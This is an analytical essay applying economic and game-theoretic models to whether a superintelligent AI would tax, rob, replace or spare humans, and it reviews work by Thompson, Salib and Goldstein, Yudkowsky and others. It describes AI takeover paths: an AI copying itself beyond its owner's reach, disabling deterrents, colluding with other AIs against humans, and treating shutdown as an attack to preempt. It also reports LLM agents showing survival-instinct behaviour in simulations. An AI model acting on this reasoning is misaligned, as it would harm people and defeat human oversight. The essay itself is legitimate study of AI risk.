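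### Moving to a rival

Next, Thompson makes the AI too strong for any government to punish but gives it equally strong rivals. None can rob another, so each controls theft in its own area. The humans can move some of their zinc production to a neighbouring area.

Suppose the local AI can steal 10 units this year, but people would then leave and it would get only 2 units in each later year. If it skims 6 units every year instead, they stay. Both strategies yield 12 units over two years, and skimming yields more after that. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft", in which AIs compete for people by taking less from them.

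People gain by moving only if the rival takes less than the local AI would. Thompson suggests that the rival might want less zinc, be more benevolent or be better at stealing. He doesn't derive the rival's restraint from the game, and he notes elsewhere that the AIs might collude. Threatening to leave also gives people little leverage if the AI mainly wants the mines, which would stay behind.

### The stationary bandit

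In the third step there is one dominant AI and nowhere to go. Thompson relies here on economist Mancur Olson's account of the stationary bandit. A roving bandit takes everything he finds, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. A bandit who settles down and keeps other robbers out can take from the same people every year. If they expect to lose their whole harvest, they won't plant much, so he does better by taking a regular share. Olson called the bandit's stake in their output an encompassing interest.

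For example, suppose villagers would grow 100 sacks of grain without taxes, and one sack fewer for each percentage point of tax. A tax of 100% brings in nothing, because the villagers grow nothing. The bandit gets the most from a tax of 50%, when the villagers grow 50 sacks and he takes 25. They keep the other 25, compared with 100 if there were no tax.

Thompson gives the AI a choice between taxing forever and seizing everything at once. Let T be what it gets each period from taxing, S what it gets in the period when it seizes everything, and s what it gets in each later period from people who by then produce little, with S > T > s. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value to the AI now of one unit received in the next period.

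1. Taxing forever is worth T + δT + δ²T + …, which adds up to T/(1 − δ).
2. Seizing everything is worth S now and s in every later period, or S + δs/(1 − δ).
3. Taxing is at least as good if T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).
4. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δS + δs, which rearranges to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right side is what the AI gives up now by taxing. The left side is what it would lose in the next period by having seized everything, discounted to the present. With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, the condition is 8δ ≥ 4, so δ must be at least 0.5:

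| δ | Value of taxing | Value of seizing | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.6 | 10.9 | Seizes |
| 0.5 | 12 | 12 | Is indifferent |
| 0.9 | 60 | 28 | Taxes |

The skimming AI in the previous step faces the same condition, with s standing for what it can still get after people leave.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. But the discount factor δ also has to reflect the chance that the AI will still be in charge. Suppose it values the next period at 0.99 of this one, but sees an even chance that a newer AI will replace it before then. Its effective δ is 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, and it seizes everything. A human resistance with some chance of success would have the same effect.

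People may avoid the worst outcome in this model and still live badly, because the condition compares only the AI's own gains. T may leave them with barely enough to keep working. Thompson says enslavement fits the same logic. A patient owner would provide food, health care and education to the extent that they increase what the slaves produce.

### Trading on credit

In the last step, Thompson assumes that the AI meets the humans only once, perhaps because many AIs have insecure claims to the same zinc and none expects to keep it. The obvious prediction is that the AI takes everything.

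But the humans decide how much to produce before the AI acts. Thompson borrows this case from Peter Leeson's study of banditry in late precolonial west central Africa.

1. If the humans produce a large surplus, the AI steals it.
2. They foresee this and produce only enough to live on, so there is almost nothing to steal.
3. The AI can ignore them and use its time elsewhere, or pay in advance for zinc that they will produce later.
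4. If it pays, they produce the zinc and hand it over to settle the debt. If they don't, it takes what little they have.

The AI pays the humans if βE ≥ I, where E is its gain from trade, I is its gain from ignoring them, and β is the discount factor for waiting until they deliver. If E is 6 and I is 3, β must be at least 0.5 for the AI to pay.

Thompson's payoffs suggest that this scenario leaves humans no worse off than they would be under a single dominant AI, although he calls it the bleakest scenario and says that they would be worse off. When the AI pays in advance, the humans get the same payoff as they do from trade under credible sanctions, while the dominant AI's subjects pay a tax and receive nothing.

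People do so well partly because the game leaves out two things. It ends when the zinc arrives, but an AI that can take anything could then take back any of its payment that people hadn't already used up. The game also doesn't let the AI force people to work. In *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, an online discussion of whether a superintelligence would trade with people, one participant points out that it wouldn't need to trade if it could force them to work.

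### When the AI can replace the humans

In all these cases, the AI's best alternative to dealing with humans is rather poor, because after it seizes everything, the land lies half idle and yields only s. But an AI might put its own machines on the land. Thompson's result then depends on whether human output is worth more to the AI than anything else it could do with the same land, energy and materials.

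To include this, let v be what the AI could get in each later period by removing the people and using their resources itself. If removal costs nothing, v takes the place of s, and the condition for taxing becomes

δ(S − v) ≥ S − T.

With S = 10 and T = 6 as before:

| Value of the resources without humans (v) | Smallest δ at which the AI taxes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.8 |
| 5.9 | 0.98 |
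| 6 or more | No δ below 1 is high enough |

Once v reaches T, no amount of patience protects anyone, because the AI gains both now and later by removing the people.

If removing people is expensive, patience can do harm. Suppose v is 8 and building the machines and removing the people costs 20 units. If δ is below 0.5, the AI seizes everything and leaves people in poverty, as before. If δ is between 0.5 and about 0.89, the AI taxes them. If δ is higher, the AI replaces them, because it is willing to bear a large cost now to get 8 units a period instead of 6. Thompson warns that designing AIs to care only about the short term could backfire by encouraging them to plunder. That is right when the AI needs human workers, but when it can do without them, a short-term outlook may stop it from investing in their replacement.

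An AI that taxes people today may replace them later. If v starts at 2 and grows by 5% a year while T stays at 6, v exceeds T after about 23 years.

Thompson only briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. He argues that it would have little reason to steal, though it might harm people by accident, for instance through pollution. People might then pay it to stop. But an AI that needs no human labour may still want the land under people's homes. And a payment works only if people have something that the AI values and can't take.

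Gans's argument doesn't close this gap. He argues that the AI has a reason to avoid building a helper that seeks power, but he also shows that the AI can safely employ research AIs. A mining AI that didn't seek power would be just as safe, so the AI could replace human miners without creating a rival.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) offers a human parallel in rentier states, whose governments live mainly on oil revenue rather than taxes on their people's work. The paper argues that such governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens, as would governments living on taxes from AI. It says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Those two countries suggest that a ruler who doesn't need people's labour may still spend money on them. But such a ruler needs some other reason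 to do so, such as fear of revolt, which Thompson's dominant AI does not have.

### Does comparative advantage help?

Thompson uses comparative advantage to explain why an AI would value human output. Even if the AI is better at everything, its time has more valuable uses than mining zinc.

Suppose one of the AI's machines can produce either 100 engineering designs or 10 tonnes of zinc in an hour, while a person can produce 1 design or 1 tonne. The AI gives up 10 designs for each tonne of zinc it produces, while the person gives up only 1. If people mine and the AI designs, both can gain by trading a tonne for, say, 5 designs.

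This reasoning takes the person's existence as given. But the person needs land for food and housing, which the AI could cover with solar panels to run more machines. A machine mines a tonne in six minutes. If the land that supports an hour of human work could run a machine for more than six minutes, the AI gets more zinc without the person.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, makes the same objection, that comparative advantage doesn't imply that people can produce more with a given amount of sunlight than a superintelligence can. He adds that Europeans could often gain more by taking Native Americans' land than by trading with them, and that horses went to glue factories when their work no longer paid for their hay.

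One participant in the discussion of horses replies that the AI's opportunity cost is what counts, the value of what it gives up by doing a job itself. That is correct, but the AI also incurs an opportunity cost by leaving land to humans.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, shows how this could happen in an ordinary market, without any theft. He writes the economy's output as

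Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ,

where A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and W is land. The exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output added by one more worker, which is aA Lᵃ⁻¹ Kᵇ Wᶜ.

If AIs can do every job, adding AIs increases L. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of g while land stays fixed, the wage is multiplied by g^(a + b − 1), which equals g^(−c). If c is 0.1 and labour and capital grow a thousandfold, wages fall by half unless technology improves. Better technology could more than make up for this, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years, but he expects progress to slow eventually as technology nears physical limits. He guesses that human wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

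People always have some comparative advantage in this model and can always find work at some wage. But that wage may not buy enough food, because an AI that does the same job may need less energy than a human body. Barnett stresses that his forecast is about wages and that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity. Under Thompson's dominant AI, they couldn't count on any of these, since the AI could take the assets that pay for them.

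The opposing view is that humans and AIs are too different for one to replace the other completely. *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people can therefore specialise, trade and become more productive. It also acknowledges that comparative advantage alone doesn't guarantee people enough to eat.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that people could still be useful by checking AI output that might otherwise create liabilities, deciding what AIs should aim for, and handling situations in which nobody can assign probabilities. It calls the last advantage "strictly provisional". The first two are much less useful to the AI in Thompson's model, a paperclip maker that already has a goal and faces no liabilities because nobody can punish it.

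People may also gain little from trading with a much stronger AI, even if they survive. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) models agents that can only trade. When some agents are much more powerful than the rest, the weaker agents don't use the stronger ones' products or services in equilibrium and gain nothing from them.

None of this proves that a superintelligence would kill anyone. Yudkowsky's post answers people who expect AIs to leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, and he argues that an AI wouldn't give up even that much without a reason. A comment in *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a LessWrong discussion of the post, replies that AIs might spare people even without trade, because they might care a little about what happens to them. Caring slightly would be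 enough when sparing people means giving up so little sunlight. Thompson's model excludes this possibility by assuming that the AI gives no weight to human welfare.

### When there are many humans and many AIs

Thompson treats humanity as one player and, in the stationary-bandit case, the AI as another. A single dominant AI bears the whole loss if it ruins its subjects. But if a hundred AIs could all tax the same people, one that seized everything would keep all the loot and bear only about a hundredth of the later loss. Rules about who may take what could solve this problem.

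AIs can develop some such rules. In the experiments in *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents built on GPT and DeepSeek models had to share scarce access to opportunities. Without being told to follow any economic strategy, they began making transfers and loans, promising each other access, and trading votes for it. When the agents elected one of themselves and the system let that agent allocate access, economic differences grew, but fewer agents went without access for long periods. The software carried out these decisions and determined which rights each agent could use. The experiments therefore show how agents behave under rules that something else enforces, whereas Thompson's AIs would have to enforce their own.

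*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models how populations of humans and AIs grow. Humans do work that keeps AIs aligned with them, but as AIs multiply, each one gets less of it, and alignment eventually disappears. If the AIs can also grow faster than humans without this work, the human population falls towards zero. The same can happen because people leave the work to others: everyone benefits from it, including those who do none, so selection gradually eliminates the people who do it. Humans can disappear in this model even while the AIs still depend on them for their technology.

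## Do the models' assumptions fit humans and AI agents?

Gans and Thompson study an AI that is, or could become, stronger than every human. For now, humans own the computers that AI systems run on, and the law treats the systems as property. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that an owner may copy, restrict, retrain or delete an AI. The courts and the police would side with the owner.

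### Which side is weak?

If we rank humans and AIs by their current strength, the AI is the weaker agent in the jungle economy. Its owner can take everything it produces, and it uses only what the owner allows.

Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems into three groups by power. Humans can reliably control low-power systems, moderate-power systems might win or lose a conflict with humans, and high-power systems could reliably overpower humanity. They put today's systems in the low-power group, though their example is GPT-4, from 2023.

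For human power to become negligible, an AI would first have to get beyond its owner's reach, for example by copying itself to computers the owner doesn't control. It would also need chips and electricity that people couldn't cut off. And it would have to hold off police and armies, or persuade them not to act.

Much of human power comes from what people hold, as in Jordan's leading pillage game. People can switch an AI off only while they control the data centres and power stations it runs on. Legal authority also lasts only while officials obey it. Salib and Goldstein expect officials to keep enforcing the law even in a serious conflict, because it gives millions of people the same idea of what everyone else will do.

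### AIs that act for someone else

The models treat every agent as a taker with its own interests, but an AI that obeys its owner is better described as part of the owner's power. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo are all human and have powers of 5, 4 and 3, so that nobody dares to attack. If Ada acquires an obedient AI that adds 3 to her power, she has 8 of the 15 units and can eliminate both Ben and Cleo, who are now the weak agents because they have no strong AI.

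An AI might also value what happens to people for its own sake. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose giving an AI the objective of increasing human power. They measure a person's power by how many goals that person could reach, so the AI doesn't need to know which goals people have. Someone who can be sure of reaching any one of k goals has log₂ k bits of power, so two goals give 1 bit and four give 2.

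A person with W bits adds −2^(−W) to the AI's score at any moment. If the AI takes away Ben's last choice between two options, he falls from 1 bit to 0 and the score drops by ½. If Ada already has at least 1 bit, giving her more raises the score by less than ½, however much she gets, so the AI never takes Ben's last choice to empower her.

This protection is weaker in a larger group. If the AI takes Ben's last choice and raises both Ada and Cleo from 1 bit to 3, they add ⅜ each, for a total of ¾, which outweighs the ½ Ben loses. The general formula is −2^(−ξW). Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1 but allow higher values. To protect one person's last choice against any possible gain to eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33.

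In a jungle economy, an AI with this objective could choose first and still leave people a great deal, so their weakness would matter much less. But Salib and Goldstein stress that nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI such an objective.

### Appetites and shortages

Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. There are infinitely many, so it never has enough. In Piccione and Rubinstein's model, if the strongest agent had such a goal, it would leave nothing for anyone else.

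Salib and Goldstein reach nearly the opposite conclusion. The AI always has more primes to find and so a valuable use for its chips, so it may prefer to hire people for jobs that would otherwise take up chip time. Their argument holds only if people don't use up whatever the AI is short of.

For example, suppose a robot can service a rack of servers with 1 hour of chip time and 1 unit of energy. A person needs no chip time but takes 5 units of energy to support.

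- If chips are scarce and an hour of chip time is worth 100 units of energy, the robot costs 101 and the person 5. The AI hires the person.
- If chips are plentiful and an hour is worth 1 unit, the robot costs 2 and the person still costs 5. The AI uses the robot.

In the second case, Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would seize the power supply and let people starve. They suggest that a more capable AI might end an energy shortage by building fusion reactors. But an AI short of chips has a strong incentive to make more, and each new chip needs electricity, so energy may become scarce again.

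### What an attack would cost

Pillage uses up no resources in Jordan's model, but a war between humans and AIs would probably destroy a great deal. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* analyses such a conflict with a bargaining model from the study of war. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side therefore expects to get 40% of the original resources by fighting, and both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than 40%.

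Bargaining can fail when the two sides disagree about their chances. If each believes it would win 65% of the time, each expects 52% from war, and no split can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the weapons would be new. In the jungle model, by contrast, everybody knows the power ranking.

As the AI gets stronger, humans depend less on their chance of winning and more on the damage a war would do:

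| AI's chance of winning | Share of resources war destroys | Least humans would accept | Least the AI would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 99% | 20% | 0.8% | 79.2% | 20% |
| 99% | 1% | 1% | 98% | 1% |

In the second row, humans might still get a fifth of everything, because the AI also gains by avoiding the damage. In the third row, the two sides have almost nothing left to bargain over. Goldstein expects the damage from conflict to shrink like this as the gap in power becomes extreme, and compares such a conflict to people stepping on ant-hills.

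Humans could try to ensure that an AI would lose a lot by attacking them. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI attacked. People would lose less than the AI would, since most ordinary computing runs on other hardware. The threat is also fairly credible, because people who are about to lose everything would lose little more by carrying it out. But a strong enough AI would disable the system first, and a false alarm might trigger it.

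### Copies, mergers and upgrades

In the ruling-coalition model, each agent has a fixed amount of power. Suppose Ada has 5 units of power, Ben has 4, and Cleo is an AI that can increase hers by copying herself. If the copies share her goal and can coordinate, they count as one agent, as Salib and Goldstein argue.

| Cleo's power | Who survives |
|---|---|
| 3 | All three |
| 4 | Ben and Cleo |
| 5 | Ada and Cleo |
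| 6 to 9 | All three |
| 10 | Cleo |

Cleo could go through the whole table as fast as she could find computers to run on. Ada and Ben would have good reason to eliminate her while she still had 3, but each would then face the other.

Exact ties in power seem very unlikely among people, but AI copies with separate interests could be exactly equal if they run identical programs on identical hardware. Two such copies could then safely combine against a somewhat stronger human.

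AIs that aren't copies may also act together. Goldstein suggests they might begin with strikes, then pool their money, and eventually protect one another by force.

Mergers would remove the protection that a weak agent gets from being a tie-breaker between stronger ones. A human with a power of 20 is safe beside two rival AIs with powers of 500 and 490, but would not be safe if they merged into one AI with a power of 990.

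Upgrades can lead to war even when both sides agree about their present strength. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning this year, the AI's chance will be 90% next year, and war in either year would destroy 20% of all resources. Humans expect 40% if they fight now. If they wait, the AI will expect 72% from war and won't settle for less, so humans can get at most 28%. The AI could promise them more, but nothing would force it to keep the promise once it was stronger.

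Goldstein therefore proposes capping increases in AI capabilities. Salib and Goldstein support some legal rights for AIs but would deny them any right to improve or reproduce themselves.

### Could contracts make peace pay?

The rights that Salib and Goldstein do support are to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They start from a game without these rights, in which "attack" means permanently stopping the other side from pursuing its goals. Shutting down or retraining an AI counts as an attack. The payoffs are illustrative:

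| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave the AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down. A treaty against attacking wouldn't help either, since a winner could abolish the court meant to enforce it.

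Small contracts are easier to enforce. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and if either side failed to deliver, the other could sue. In the model, each side gains 3 from each trade, so after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful attack.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and argue that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But if discounting is steep enough, no number of trades is enough. If a side values each trade at δ times the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is only 3,000 when δ is 0.999. For trade to be worth more than attack, δ must be above 0.9994. With one trade a day, that means a gain a year away must be worth at least 80% as much as the same gain now, after allowing for the risk that trade will end.

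Under these payoffs, an attacker also receives 5,000 in total whenever it strikes, as if it gave up everything it had already earned. If an AI could keep its earnings, it would need to expect at least another 1,667 trades at every point for trading to be worth more than attacking.

Even when trade is worth more than attack, each side does better to attack if it expects the other to. Suppose humans either attack at the start or never do. The AI's choice then depends on how confident it is that they won't:

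| Trades the AI expects if there is peace | Value to the AI | Confidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 4% |

Salib and Goldstein recognise that mutual attack remains an equilibrium. They propose granting the rights early, while humans could still take everything an AI produces, because giving up that income would show that humans meant to cooperate. The rights would also make punishment possible, since an AI with property has something to lose. In return, AIs might have to report how they use their computing power and stay out of weapons and politics.

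As evidence that trade reduces violence, Salib and Goldstein cite Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims, which have less religious conflict today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis given Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases the two sides were much closer in power than humans and a superintelligence would be. Salib and Goldstein concede that cooperation is impossible at the limit of AI power, because such an AI would lose almost nothing by attacking and gain nothing from trade.

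Thompson's condition for taxing people instead of robbing them supports the economic part of this argument, since the condition and the argument both depend on future gains that an attack would destroy. The legal part requires courts that the stronger side won't overrule. Jordan's dollar-voting game and the civilized jungle show how binding rules can protect the weak, but both take the rules as given.

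### Whose property would AIs respect?

If there were many AIs, they might want property rules to protect them from one another. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that such rules needn't cover humans. When a farmer takes eggs from his hens, his neighbours don't conclude that he will steal from them. Similarly, an AI could take human property without losing the trust of other AIs.

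The supplement argues that AIs may also have ways of trusting each other that humans can't share. Two AIs might inspect each other's minds, or jointly build a successor that serves the goals of both. Humans couldn't tell an honest design for such a successor from a deceptive one.

The supplement also describes an imaginary city in which the law gives mice most of the property and all the important decisions, and the human residents have to obey. It predicts that the humans would soon be in charge, even if nobody could say when or how.

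The ruling-coalition model shows why selective trust is dangerous. Suppose Ada and Ben are now AIs with powers of 5 and 4, and Cleo is a human with 3. If nobody can make a binding promise, all three survive. If Ada and Ben can bind themselves to each other, they can safely eliminate Cleo, which raises Ada's share of the prize from 42% to 56% and Ben's from 33% to 44%.

Rivalry between AIs doesn't protect humans in Jordan's leading pillage game either. If two AIs hold 40 units each and humans hold 20, each AI can take 10 from the humans and safely stop at 50, because neither AI can then overpower the other.

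A participant in an online forum debate argues that secure property is an equilibrium when there are many agents who don't know how their power will change, and who either dislike risk or could gain from investment, trade or specialisation. Any group that robs a weaker one has to worry that somebody will later do the same to it.

None of the three basic models includes this uncertainty, but a short calculation shows what it could do. Suppose ten equally strong AIs and the humans share 100 units, and each AI values x units at √x. If humans have 10 units, each AI has 9 under a rule that protects everybody. Under a rule that protects only the strong, each AI has 10, but it loses everything if it later becomes as weak as the humans. If q is the chance of that, an AI prefers the rule that protects everybody when

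√9 > (1 − q)√10,

which means that q must be above about 5%. The required chance rises with the amount that humans own:

| Share of resources that humans hold | Chance of becoming weak above which AIs prefer to protect everybody |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 90% | 68% |

Humans own almost everything today, so AIs would have a great deal to gain by leaving them out of the rules.

AIs might also avoid the risk with a rule that protects every AI, however weak, and no human. The main dispute is whether that rule would last. The forum argument implies that once the strong have excluded one group, the next weakest has reason to fear being excluded too. But Goldstein stresses that agreements to limit conflict need obvious lines that everyone recognises, and the difference between AIs and humans may be one.

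Another participant in the forum debate compares humans to retired people, who own a lot but no longer work. The young don't vote to seize retirees' savings, partly because they expect to retire themselves and care about their parents. These reasons may not apply to AIs. The young would also find it hard to organise a seizure, but this participant doubts that much smarter AIs would find it hard for long.

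### Simulations with language-model agents

Several research groups have put language models into simulated societies in which agents can take from one another. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) simulated a world with two resources, food and land. Each day, an agent could farm, trade or fight others for what they had, and its main motive was survival. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025), a survey of such research, describes the project as a study of how cooperation and government can emerge from Hobbes's state of nature.

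Later simulations give agents more choices. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), they can hunt, reproduce, send messages and give each other health points. They can also rob others of health points, or fight, which harms the victim without enriching the attacker. The baseline test used eight independent runs per language model. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports behaviour resembling a survival instinct in agents that could gather, share, reproduce and attack, although their instructions didn't mention survival. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which agents tended to overuse shared resources, and to stop cooperating when their survival was at stake.

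We can learn little about very unequal agents from most of this work. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) notes that earlier simulations either gave all agents the same choices or imposed institutions from outside. Its own simulation, SovSim, gives one agent the right to take everything left in a shared pool, which is much closer to the strongest agent's position in the jungle.

Being strong can also use up resources, which the jungle model leaves out. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents use energy whenever they generate text, and larger models use more. They regain energy by doing jobs or receiving donations, and they shut down when they run out. Smaller models were unexpectedly resilient when resources were scarce.

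*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets five agents write laws as computer code and vote on them. A law can fine an agent for taking too much, move resources between agents or exile someone. When resources were plentiful, self-government raised the survival rate of the whole community by 22.5 percentage points. This advantage disappeared when the harvest couldn't support all five agents. Agents with savings from earlier rounds were much less inclined to exile anyone.

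Here, as in the jungle, the weak are safer when there is enough for everyone. But how readily these agents sacrificed others or themselves also depended on one sentence in the experimenters' description of the situation. The assumption of fixed preferences in the jungle, pillage and ruling-coalition models therefore fits these agents poorly.
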